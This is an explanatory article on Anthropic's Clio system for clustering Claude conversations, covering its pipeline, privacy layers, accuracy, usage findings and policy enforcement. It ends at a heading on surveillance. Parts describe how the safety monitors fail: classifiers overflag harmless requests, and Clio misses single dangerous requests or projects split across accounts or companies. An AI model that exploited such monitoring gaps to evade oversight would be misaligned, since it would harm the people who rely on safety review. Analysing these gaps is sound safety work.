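# Clio: Anthropic's system for studying how Claude is used

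## How Clio turns conversations into categories

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, the company's AI assistant, without having employees read the conversations. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Claude summarizes each conversation in a large sample, a clustering algorithm groups similar summaries, and Claude then names and describes each group. Analysts doing research see only the descriptions and sizes of the groups. Anthropic announced the system on 12 December 2024 in the post *Clio* (2024). According to a notice the company added to the post on 24 August 2026, the system is now called Anthropic Insights.

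*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), the technical paper released with the announcement, gives four reasons why AI companies knew so little about how their products were used. People tell chatbots private things and business secrets. Reading conversations all day is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. A company that publishes usage figures also gives its competitors information about its customers. Clio's design addresses the first three problems. Software cannot fix the fourth, and Anthropic chose to publish Claude's most common uses while acknowledging that this could hurt it commercially.

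Anthropic also had a research motive for building Clio. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Clio builds its categories from the conversations themselves, so it can find ones that nobody had listed in advance. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea, led the project and built a first prototype with Deep Ganguli. Miles McCain built the version that runs at scale.

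### From a conversation to a cluster

A run starts with a sample, which Anthropic can draw in two ways. It can pick Claude's replies at random and keep the latest one selected from each conversation, along with everything before it. This makes long conversations more likely to be included because they contain more replies. Or it can pick conversations directly, which gives short and long ones the same chance. The 2024 study of general usage picked a million conversations directly, while the comparison between languages sampled replies, with a sample of about 2.3 million, so percentages from the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. An analyst can also narrow the sample beforehand by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

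Clio next extracts facets. A facet is a question with one answer per conversation, such as what language it is in, how many turns it has, or what the user wants. Ordinary code counts the turns. For most other facets, Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. Anthropic prompted it to answer open-ended questions in at most two sentences, always in English, with no names or other proper nouns. Anthropic (2026) notes that a poorly worded question can cause Clio to put conversations into categories that misrepresent them.

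Clio tallies answers that are numbers or labels from a fixed set, and it clusters open-ended answers. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), Anthropic applied 17 facets to 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. Some facets used a few fixed labels, for instance to classify conversations by how much was at stake in the task. The open-ended facet for users' requests produced 185 clusters.

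Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the steps with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations. One user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user wanted to use less of the graphics processor (GPU) while fine-tuning, or further training, an existing language model. The model summarized this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model, dropping the broken grammar and the name of the software function. Later steps use only this summary, so they cannot restore what it leaves out or correct what it gets wrong.

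To compare such sentences in bulk, the system converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Clio used a publicly available embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers for each text. Which conversations end up close together depends on the facet being summarized. The GPU question should be near other questions about training models when the summaries describe topic, but it might be near terse one-liners on any subject when they describe prompting style.

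An algorithm called k-means then divides the space into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centers. It assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each pass reduces the total squared distance between points and their centers. The algorithm may not reach the smallest possible total, and where it stops depends on where the centers started. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it has little in common with the others.

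Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum more than a set of separate clumps, but that k-means still picks out usable neighborhoods in it. The borders between these neighborhoods are partly arbitrary. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. The number of clusters, k, can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps its exact values secret because someone operating many accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

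At this point each cluster is an unnamed set of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its center. Without the contrasting summaries, the model might call the GPU question's cluster "Help with programming", which would fit many neighboring clusters just as well. Sonnet writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. It named the GPU question's cluster "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

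### Sorting clusters into a hierarchy

A run can yield thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Claude sorts them under broader headings, and sorts those headings under broader ones still. The target number of headings at each level follows from a rule:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of clusters at level l, n_base the number at the bottom, n_top the number wanted at the top, and L the number of levels. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and 3 levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the target for the middle level is 100 clusters. The prompts allow Claude to create between half and one and a half times the target, here 50 to 150.

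Building a level takes several steps because the names and descriptions of all the clusters may be too long for Claude to read at once. Clio embeds the names and descriptions and uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40. For each neighborhood, Claude reads the clusters in it and the nearest ones outside it, then proposes broader headings. Claude then merges near-duplicate headings from different neighborhoods and assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of headings before Claude assigns the clusters so that their order does not bias the choice. Finally, Claude renames each heading to match the clusters assigned to it.

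Clio placed the GPU question's cluster under "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and placed that category under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The same top-level category also included another WildChat user's question, about concepts that are epistemologically real but not metaphysically real. An analyst can learn very little from a category that covers both graphics processors and metaphysics, so the useful information here is in the lower levels.

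Analysts at Anthropic browse the results in two views. The tree view lists the hierarchy, and clicking a heading shows its description and the clusters below it. The map view uses an algorithm called UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to two, placing each conversation on a plane where related clusters tend to appear near one another. An analyst can color the map by a second facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish, to see which topics attract Spanish speakers. None of the paper's results depend on this reduction to two dimensions.

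Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Facet extraction accounts for $45.00 of that because it is the step where a model reads every conversation in full. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs $0.06. The estimate assumes 2024 prices, an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and a single summary of each conversation. A run with many model-written facets, like the Stanford one, should cost several times as much at the same prices.

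### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small group, or a particular organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Research runs use four safeguards to keep such information from the analyst.

Clio's earliest privacy safeguard is the summary prompt, which instructs the model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. Nothing enforces this instruction at this stage, so summaries that include such details still go on to clustering.

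Next, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts separately because one heavy user could otherwise fill a cluster alone. The paper's text doesn't specify these minimums. In *Clio*, a blog post from launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that the goal was to have no cluster with fewer than 1,000 users. But the paper's cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, so 1,000 users was probably not a rule for every run. By 2026 the system also merged clusters that were too small to pass on their own, so some released clusters combine distinct activities, as Anthropic points out.

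Sonnet gets the same instruction to omit private details when it writes the cluster descriptions, so a name that slipped through a summary may still be removed at this step. Private details are also less likely to appear because Sonnet has to describe what 50 summaries have in common, and they seldom share a detail specific to one person.

Finally, a privacy auditor, again Claude with a special prompt, reads each cluster's name and description and scores them from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies no one). The system removes clusters that score below 3, the score for text that might describe only a few thousand people. The scale measures only identifiability, so a sensitive subject doesn't lower the score. Among the sample ratings in the auditor's prompt, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, while a request for help with the website of a named bubble tea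 shop gets a 2.

Three of these layers depend on Claude's judgment of what counts as identifying, and only the thresholds are a simple count. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could survive several stages if the failures are correlated. They considered formal protections such as differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that one person's data can change the published output only by a bounded amount. They concluded that these are hard to apply to free-text descriptions. The evidence that Clio protects privacy therefore comes from testing, beginning with Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations in 2024. That evidence applies only to research runs, because Anthropic switches off the thresholds and the final audit when it uses Clio to enforce its usage policy.

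### How accurate the categories were in 2024

Anthropic's researchers checked the pipeline on synthetic conversations, whose topics they knew beforehand, and on real ones, which they read.

To test Clio on synthetic data, the researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse requests then generated subtopics, opening messages of varying length, tone and language, and the rest of each conversation. This produced 19,476 chats, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without access to the list of categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 categories as the next level of the hierarchy and had Claude assign each cluster to one of them. 94% of the chats ended up in their original category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy by language ranged from 92.7% for Georgian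 to 95.4% for English.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second synthetic set of 19,488 chats covering 18 concerning topics, such as illegal drug manufacture. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably hurt both the quality of the chats and the sorting. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

I would be wary of reading the 94% as the accuracy of an ordinary run.

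Claude wrote the chats from a tidy list of topics, each chat on a single subtopic, and then sorted them back into that list. Real conversations move between topics, and in ordinary use nobody supplies the right headings. The researchers also had Claude invent its own headings for the same data, but they judged the results only qualitatively. They found most of the results sensible, though a sizable share of the geopolitics questions landed under a heading that combined explaining complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

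In the manual review, staff read 200 real conversations next to Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Accuracy was 93% for the 100 conversations drawn at random from Claude's Free and Pro users, and 98% for the 100 that safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The 93% figure is more relevant to research on everyday use, but because it is based on only 100 conversations, the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where Claude sometimes left some requests out of the summary and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

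Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these were close calls, such as a request to analyze a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. At the next level of the hierarchy, 97% of the titles matched their contents. If errors in summarizing and assigning were independent, about one in ten random conversations would have an error in at least one of those two steps (0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90 without errors).

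The clustering figures all concern the topics of conversations. Staff tested one other kind of judgment by having Claude and reviewers score how concerning each of the same 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores put the conversations in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 2024, staff ran no such test on facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic now tells researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of those facets.

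## What Clio has reported about how people use Claude

Anthropic's first published survey of usage covered a random sample of one million conversations that people on the Free and Pro plans had with Claude between 17 and 24 October 2024. Clio grouped the conversations by the task people asked Claude to do. The ten largest groups that Tamkin and colleagues published cover about 61% of the conversations.

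| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile application development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
| Advanced AI and machine learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps and cloud infrastructure | 3.9% |
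| Digital marketing and search engine optimization | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualization | 3.5% |

The three plainly technical categories, which are web and mobile development, AI applications, and DevOps (deploying and running software), add up to 20.3% of conversations. The true share for programming could well be higher, because the other 39% of conversations were in smaller categories, some of which probably involved code.

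The small clusters include uses that a questionnaire would probably have missed. Tamkin and colleagues mention dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry", a question people liked to ask chatbots because language models often got it wrong. In another cluster, users had Claude act as game master for tabletop role-playing games.

Anthropic compared languages using its separate, larger sample, from 24 October to 13 November 2024. It divided a language's share of a cluster by its share of the whole sample. If Japanese made up 4% of all conversations and 12% of a cluster, the ratio would be 3. Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases* lists some of the topics with high ratios: economics, child health and environmental conservation for Spanish; crime fiction and elder care for Chinese; and anime and manga, economics and elder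 care for Japanese. A topic with a high ratio can still make up a tiny fraction of all conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that several clusters may describe the same activity and could have different mixes of languages.

Before Clio, outsiders studying chatbot use relied mostly on public datasets. Anthropic's researchers ran Clio on two of these, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people compare language models. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both, similar to its share on Claude, but the other uses were quite different. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS users more often tested what the models could or would do, and one large cluster was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Neither dataset represents Claude's users well, which caused problems in 2026 when outside researchers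 had to test their questions on WildChat.

### From Clio's own categories to a fixed list of tasks

Categories that Clio generates for one sample are hard to compare with other data, such as labor statistics. When Anthropic began the Economic Index in February 2025, it therefore had Claude sort conversations into an existing list of tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) matched more than four million conversations from the Free and Pro plans to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements. A request to fix a bug, for example, would match a software developer's task of modifying existing software to correct errors. The full list was too long to choose from in one step, so the researchers arranged it as a tree and had Claude pick a branch at each level.

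Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of conversations. Tasks from arts, design and media occupations, mostly writing and editing, came next at 10.3%. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks O*NET lists, but in only about 4% did they use it for at least three quarters.

Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations by how the person and Claude divided the work. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a whole task or only passed errors and corrections back to Claude until the task was done. They counted it as augmentation if the user refined the work together with Claude, or asked Claude to explain something or check work the user had already done. Augmentation made up 57% and automation 43%.

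The increase from 20.3% in October 2024 to 37.2% does not show that programming grew, because the two figures categorize technical work differently. Clio split it across several headings, including some too small for the top ten, whereas O*NET puts it under one. The samples also came from different weeks.

O*NET has its own bias because it lists only paid work. A request for a dinner recipe, for example, may be matched to a cook's task. Even when a conversation is about work, the match identifies the task, not the person's job. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in the June 2026 edition of the index, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for things other than managing.

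### How the coverage widened

The 2024 paper left business customers out of its results. Tamkin and colleagues also did not analyze usage by geography, and they listed this as one of the safeguards against misuse. Nine months later, in the third edition of the index, Anthropic (2025) reported usage by country and US state and added business use through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude.

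The locations presumably came from account or connection records, since Clio's summaries are supposed to omit them. The API data came from transcripts of requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it excludes companies that use Claude through a cloud provider. About 77% of the API transcripts counted as automation, compared with roughly half of the conversations in the Claude app. Some of that difference comes from the interface, because using a program to send Claude a thousand invoices doesn't require a conversation about them.

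The geographic results, like the language results, mostly show which uses are overrepresented in a given group. Anthropic found that people in Massachusetts were more likely than people elsewhere to ask for help with scientific research, and that Brazilians used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Software engineering was still the most common use in almost every state and country.

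In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added five "primitives", basic measures that it wants to track over time: the complexity of the task, the skill of the user and of the AI, the purpose (work, education or personal), how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded. To measure them, Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in the sample. The purpose question helps with the recipe problem because analysts can now exclude personal conversations before drawing conclusions about jobs. The success question is less reliable because Claude is grading work that Claude did. The March 2026 edition looked at how people's use of Claude changes as they gain experience.

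Anthropic has also studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. It says one of these studies covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Usage in 2026

For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples used in earlier editions with continuous sampling, which makes it possible to track usage by the hour. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are unsurprising, which suggests that the classifier isn't sorting conversations at random.

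They also show a weakness in the older surveys. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. A one-week sample accounts for that weekly cycle but not for changes over the year. For example, a sample from mid-April would have made tax advice look like a major use of Claude.

The edition also sorts conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, into more than 30 types of output. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth. These figures leave out Claude Code, where many programmers do that work, so they don't show that people had lost interest in programming with Claude. A single percentage for how people use Claude made more sense in 2024, when the survey covered one product.

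The product also affects how much people delegate. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same kind of task, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. For blog posts, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. More capable models explain only part of the autonomy gap, since 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared sessions that all used Sonnet, its mid-sized model.

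Anthropic then linked a survey to usage data, sampling up to 20 sessions for each of about 9,700 respondents. Nearly 60% expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job. People who delegated whole tasks more often were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. That could be because delegating improves their prospects, or because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more. The result held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a rough proxy for enthusiasm. The respondents were also an unusual group. Only 12% were women, roughly 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and Anthropic had excluded infrequent users.

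In November, Anthropic published a narrower study, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans from August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Writing accounted for 32.0% of the sessions in Claude. The scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results, but they used Claude much less for those tasks. Low use for gathering data is easy to understand where the work is physical. Low use for ideas is harder to interpret, because a scientist may get an idea while asking for help with an analysis, and the session would still count as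 analysis.

### What outside researchers found

Until 2026, Anthropic chose all the questions. That spring it let three outside groups write their own and ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. All the conversations came from people on individual plans, so business use was missing again. Anthropic published the early results in August.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford studied what work people delegate to Claude and who stays in charge of it. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial matters. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but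 often useful, because a failed attempt pushed people to clarify what they wanted.

The first of these results depends heavily on what counts as consequential. Claude judged this from the transcript alone, and a question about a rental contract might come from a tenant about to sign or from a student preparing for an exam. The 2024 accuracy tests covered topics, so they don't show how accurate these judgments were.

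Researchers at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. When Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. When it was eccentric, they were more intellectually engaged. These correlations don't establish that Claude's behavior caused the feelings. Claude also judged both the assistant's behavior and the user's feelings from the same text. If it reads a friendly exchange as both "warm assistant" and "happy user", some of the correlation comes from how Claude interprets the text.

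The third group, METR, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It used Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time coding agents save. Claude guesses how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares the guess with how long the task actually took:

speedup = estimated time without AI / actual time with AI

The preliminary results show larger speedups with newer models. METR also checked Claude's guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. That is encouraging, but they would correlate just as well if Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, and every speedup would then be twice as large as it should be. The comparison between models is safer, since an error of the same proportion on every task cancels out. It would still mislead if people gave newer models different kinds of tasks, or if the guesses were further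 off for those tasks.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

Along with the outside results, Anthropic released the guidance it had written to help the three groups interpret their clusters. Much of it concerns questions that force an answer. In Anthropic's example, if Claude is asked about each user's attitude toward running, it will assign one to everybody, and might decide that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. If asked what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault, however small, in every conversation.

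The wording of the clusters can make this worse. Clio prompts Claude to be specific about harm and to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe it. This is sensible for catching abuse, but in research it may lead Claude to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, so the typical one may be much milder. Anthropic recommends against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is.

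Bad questions are hard to catch because researchers can't read the conversations behind a cluster. Anthropic's teams rewrite their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. But WildChat users lean toward casual and creative requests, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

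The October 2024 survey is less affected by this problem. Nearly every conversation has a task, so Claude rarely has to invent one, and Anthropic's accuracy tests covered this kind of question. However, another run would draw the borders between categories differently. A request to polish a blog post for a small business, for example, could reasonably count as content creation, digital marketing or business strategy.

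The size of the sample can hide this. In a random sample of a million, a share of 10.4% has a standard error of √(0.104 × 0.896 / 1,000,000), or about 0.03 percentage points, which makes the decimals in the table look reliable. But academic writing is ahead of education by only 0.1 points, or about 1,000 conversations. With thousands of clusters in the sample, an average cluster holds a few hundred conversations at most, so Claude could reverse the order by putting a handful of clusters under a different heading.

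Conversations with several topics also make the shares less precise. Anthropic estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026. Each conversation counts toward only one cluster, so if the share was similar in 2024, about 100,000 conversations in the survey had at least one uncounted topic. The table is good evidence that programming and writing were major uses and that no single category dominated, but it is poor evidence for the exact ranking. A later Clio run with new headings could not show whether a category had grown by a percentage point.

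Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters only to find out what each category contains. A fixed classifier can keep the same definition of "personal use" from month to month, so a change in the share of personal use is more likely to reflect a change in what people do. The categories can include "none of these", so the classifier doesn't have to invent an answer when nothing fits. Researchers can also have people label a few hundred conversations, then use those labels to measure how often the classifier gets each category wrong and correct the totals.

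Such a classifier still works by having Claude answer a question, so replacing the underlying model could change the results even if the question's wording stayed the same. It also counts only the categories somebody thought to list, and nobody would have listed questions about how many r's are in "strawberry".

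## How Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its usage policy

Anthropic also uses Clio to find accounts that break its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. These safety runs skip the minimum thresholds and the privacy auditor's final check, which are two of the four privacy layers, and authorized staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The instructions to leave names out of summaries and cluster descriptions apparently still apply, but they matter less when a reviewer can look up the account behind a conversation.

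Tamkin and colleagues dropped the thresholds because enforcement has to find particular users, including the small groups that research runs leave out. Someone who sends Claude a flood of requests from five accounts could fill a large cluster, but a research run would discard it because it came from too few accounts.

Safety runs also cover more traffic, including some requests that businesses send directly through the API. Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with "zero retention" agreements, under which it does not keep their data.

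Anthropic's Trust and Safety team looks through the cluster titles for likely violations. Tamkin and colleagues give "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a title that would stand out. A few designated people may then read conversations behind a suspicious cluster, in a restricted environment, before deciding whether to act against the accounts.

### When employees can read conversations

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research.

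The promise doesn't cover safety runs, and the same conversation can go through both a research run and a safety run. A safety reviewer could therefore read a conversation that a researcher may see only as one of several thousand in a cluster about tax advice.

Employees also read some conversations to check that Clio works. For the 2024 accuracy review, they read 100 conversations chosen at random, whether or not a safety tool had flagged them. Tamkin and colleagues describe a general rule that a small number of employees may see conversation data for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety infrastructure. Users can therefore expect that analysts studying usage won't see their chats, but someone else at Anthropic might.

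Research runs also turn up violations. Some of the clusters from the three outside groups' 2026 runs described misuse. Anthropic shared most of these and redacted only those describing how users had got around its safeguards. It redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters it reviewed for Stanford, covering 4.28% of conversations, and 3.33% of the clusters it reviewed for Oxford, covering 3.85%. These percentages don't measure misuse, since Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described it. Because research results aren't linked to accounts, Anthropic would need a safety run or some other tool to find the users behind such a cluster.

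### Abuse spread across many accounts

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke the usage policy, and any one of them could have come from a shop owner promoting a website. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

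A filter that reads one conversation at a time has nothing to flag when the only evidence of misuse is that many accounts are making the same narrow request. That pattern is visible only across accounts, which Clio compares as a by-product of clustering.

Simpler tools can also compare accounts, for example by searching for identical text. An operator can evade these tools by rewording each prompt, but Claude will probably summarize the reworded prompts in much the same way because the request hasn't changed. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of the schemes they found used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

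In another case, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. The individual conversations did break Anthropic's rules, which prohibit explicit content, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of that kind. It says it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The pattern also made the abuse easier to find.

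In the remaining case, several accounts with heavy traffic seemed to be violating various policies. Anthropic found that their owners were reselling access to Claude without permission and removed the accounts. Resale is hard to see in a transcript because the customers' requests may be ordinary. It is easier to suspect when one account's traffic looks like it comes from many unrelated people.

Tamkin and colleagues describe the three cases briefly and don't report how many accounts were removed or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. The cases are good evidence that Clio can catch abuse that other tools miss, but they don't show how much of it Clio catches or how much staff time goes into false leads.

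### Monitoring new features and elections

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects unfamiliar kinds of misuse. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The company had tested this feature before release but thought it might have missed some problems. It used Claude to find conversations that involved the feature, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the clusters to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts. Anthropic has not described the harms it identified, so outsiders can't tell whether Clio found anything the earlier tests missed.

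For the 2024 US election, a small model first picked out conversations related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". The broad wording lets in a lot of harmless material but makes the filter less likely to exclude something important. Most of the clusters that Tamkin and colleagues mention were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, some manual review and, in some cases, account removals. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the policy prohibited at the time along with lobbying and election misinformation.

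Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings and, for repeat violators, bans. It doesn't specify how many began with Clio. In about two thirds of election-related conversations during the week of the election, users asked Claude to explain politics and current events or to analyze political data.

Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic published figures on how often conversations contained requests that broke its election rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) described as a random sample of US consumer chats from 21 to 27 September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or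 voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the rules.

That last figure, 0.002%, must be a share of all 250,000 conversations in the sample, or five conversations. Only about 1,275 conversations were about elections or voting, and 0.002% of those would be less than one conversation. Five violations would be about 0.4% of the election conversations, or one in 255.

With a count of five, any true rate between roughly 0.0006% and 0.005% is plausible. The count could also be lower than five. EconoTimes noted that another figure from the same analysis, the 0.01% of conversations asking for voting recommendations, was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If Anthropic reported violations the same way, the sample may have contained one violation or none.

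The sample is still good evidence that election abuse was rare in US consumer chats that week. It doesn't cover the API, which would be the obvious choice for anyone automating a campaign, and it predates the busiest period. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, and that misuse remained rare.

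### Checking the safety classifiers

Most of Anthropic's automated enforcement relies on classifiers, models that detect or block harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes in 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1, for a harmless chat about favorite books, to 5, for explicit threats of violence or illegal activity. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

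The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so a straight-line relationship accounts for roughly half of the variation between clusters. The clusters that don't fit the line are useful for finding classifier errors. A low concern score with many flags suggests that the classifiers are too strict, and a high score with few flags suggests that they are missing violations.

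The overflagged clusters included requests for help with users' own résumés and job applications. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in these documents triggered the classifiers, because such details also appear when someone is trying to target or track another person. The classifiers also flagged harmless security-related programming questions, requests for help choosing profile pictures, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons and damage and can look violent out of context.

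The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer, although it is also a model's judgment. They support this choice with the test against human reviewers, but safety tools had already flagged half of the 200 conversations in that test. A sample with so many clearly bad and clearly harmless conversations is easier to rank than ordinary traffic, where agreement may be lower.

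A conversation can also be concerning without breaking a rule. The scoring prompt gives potential self-harm as an example of a 4, but a person who tells Claude about suicidal thoughts has not necessarily violated the usage policy, so a classifier that enforces the policy may be right not to flag the conversation.

Comparing two models also can't reveal a mistake they both make. If Claude and the classifiers both classify a new kind of fraud as ordinary business advice, its cluster gets a low score and few flags, so nobody has a reason to examine it.

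### False accusations and missed abuse

A conversation's presence in a suspicious cluster is weak evidence against the user who wrote it. In the 2024 review, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, each from a different user, that would be 30 people. Clio also tends to give clusters titles that describe harm, which could make these users look worse than they are.

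Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster; staff investigate first. Tamkin and colleagues describe this as current practice, not a permanent commitment, and say that automated action would require more rigorous analysis and human oversight. The rule should prevent the crudest mistakes, but it reduces privacy, because an employee often has to read an innocent user's conversations to clear that user. The accuracy tests cover the clusters but don't measure how often investigators reach the wrong conclusion.

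Clio is much less useful for detecting a single dangerous request. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, the dangerous one has a 5% chance of being among the 50 that Claude draws on to name the cluster. Even if Claude reads it, Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the group. The average concern score doesn't help much either, since even ten conversations scored 5 among 990 scored 1 would raise the average only from 1 to 1.04.

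Turning off the thresholds keeps small clusters from being deleted, but it doesn't solve this, because the request is lost inside a large cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to rare but very consequential misuse, and that it can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. Someone could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies' models. Anthropic therefore uses Clio alongside classifiers and Claude's refusals, which can work on a single conversation.

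### Surveillance and government access

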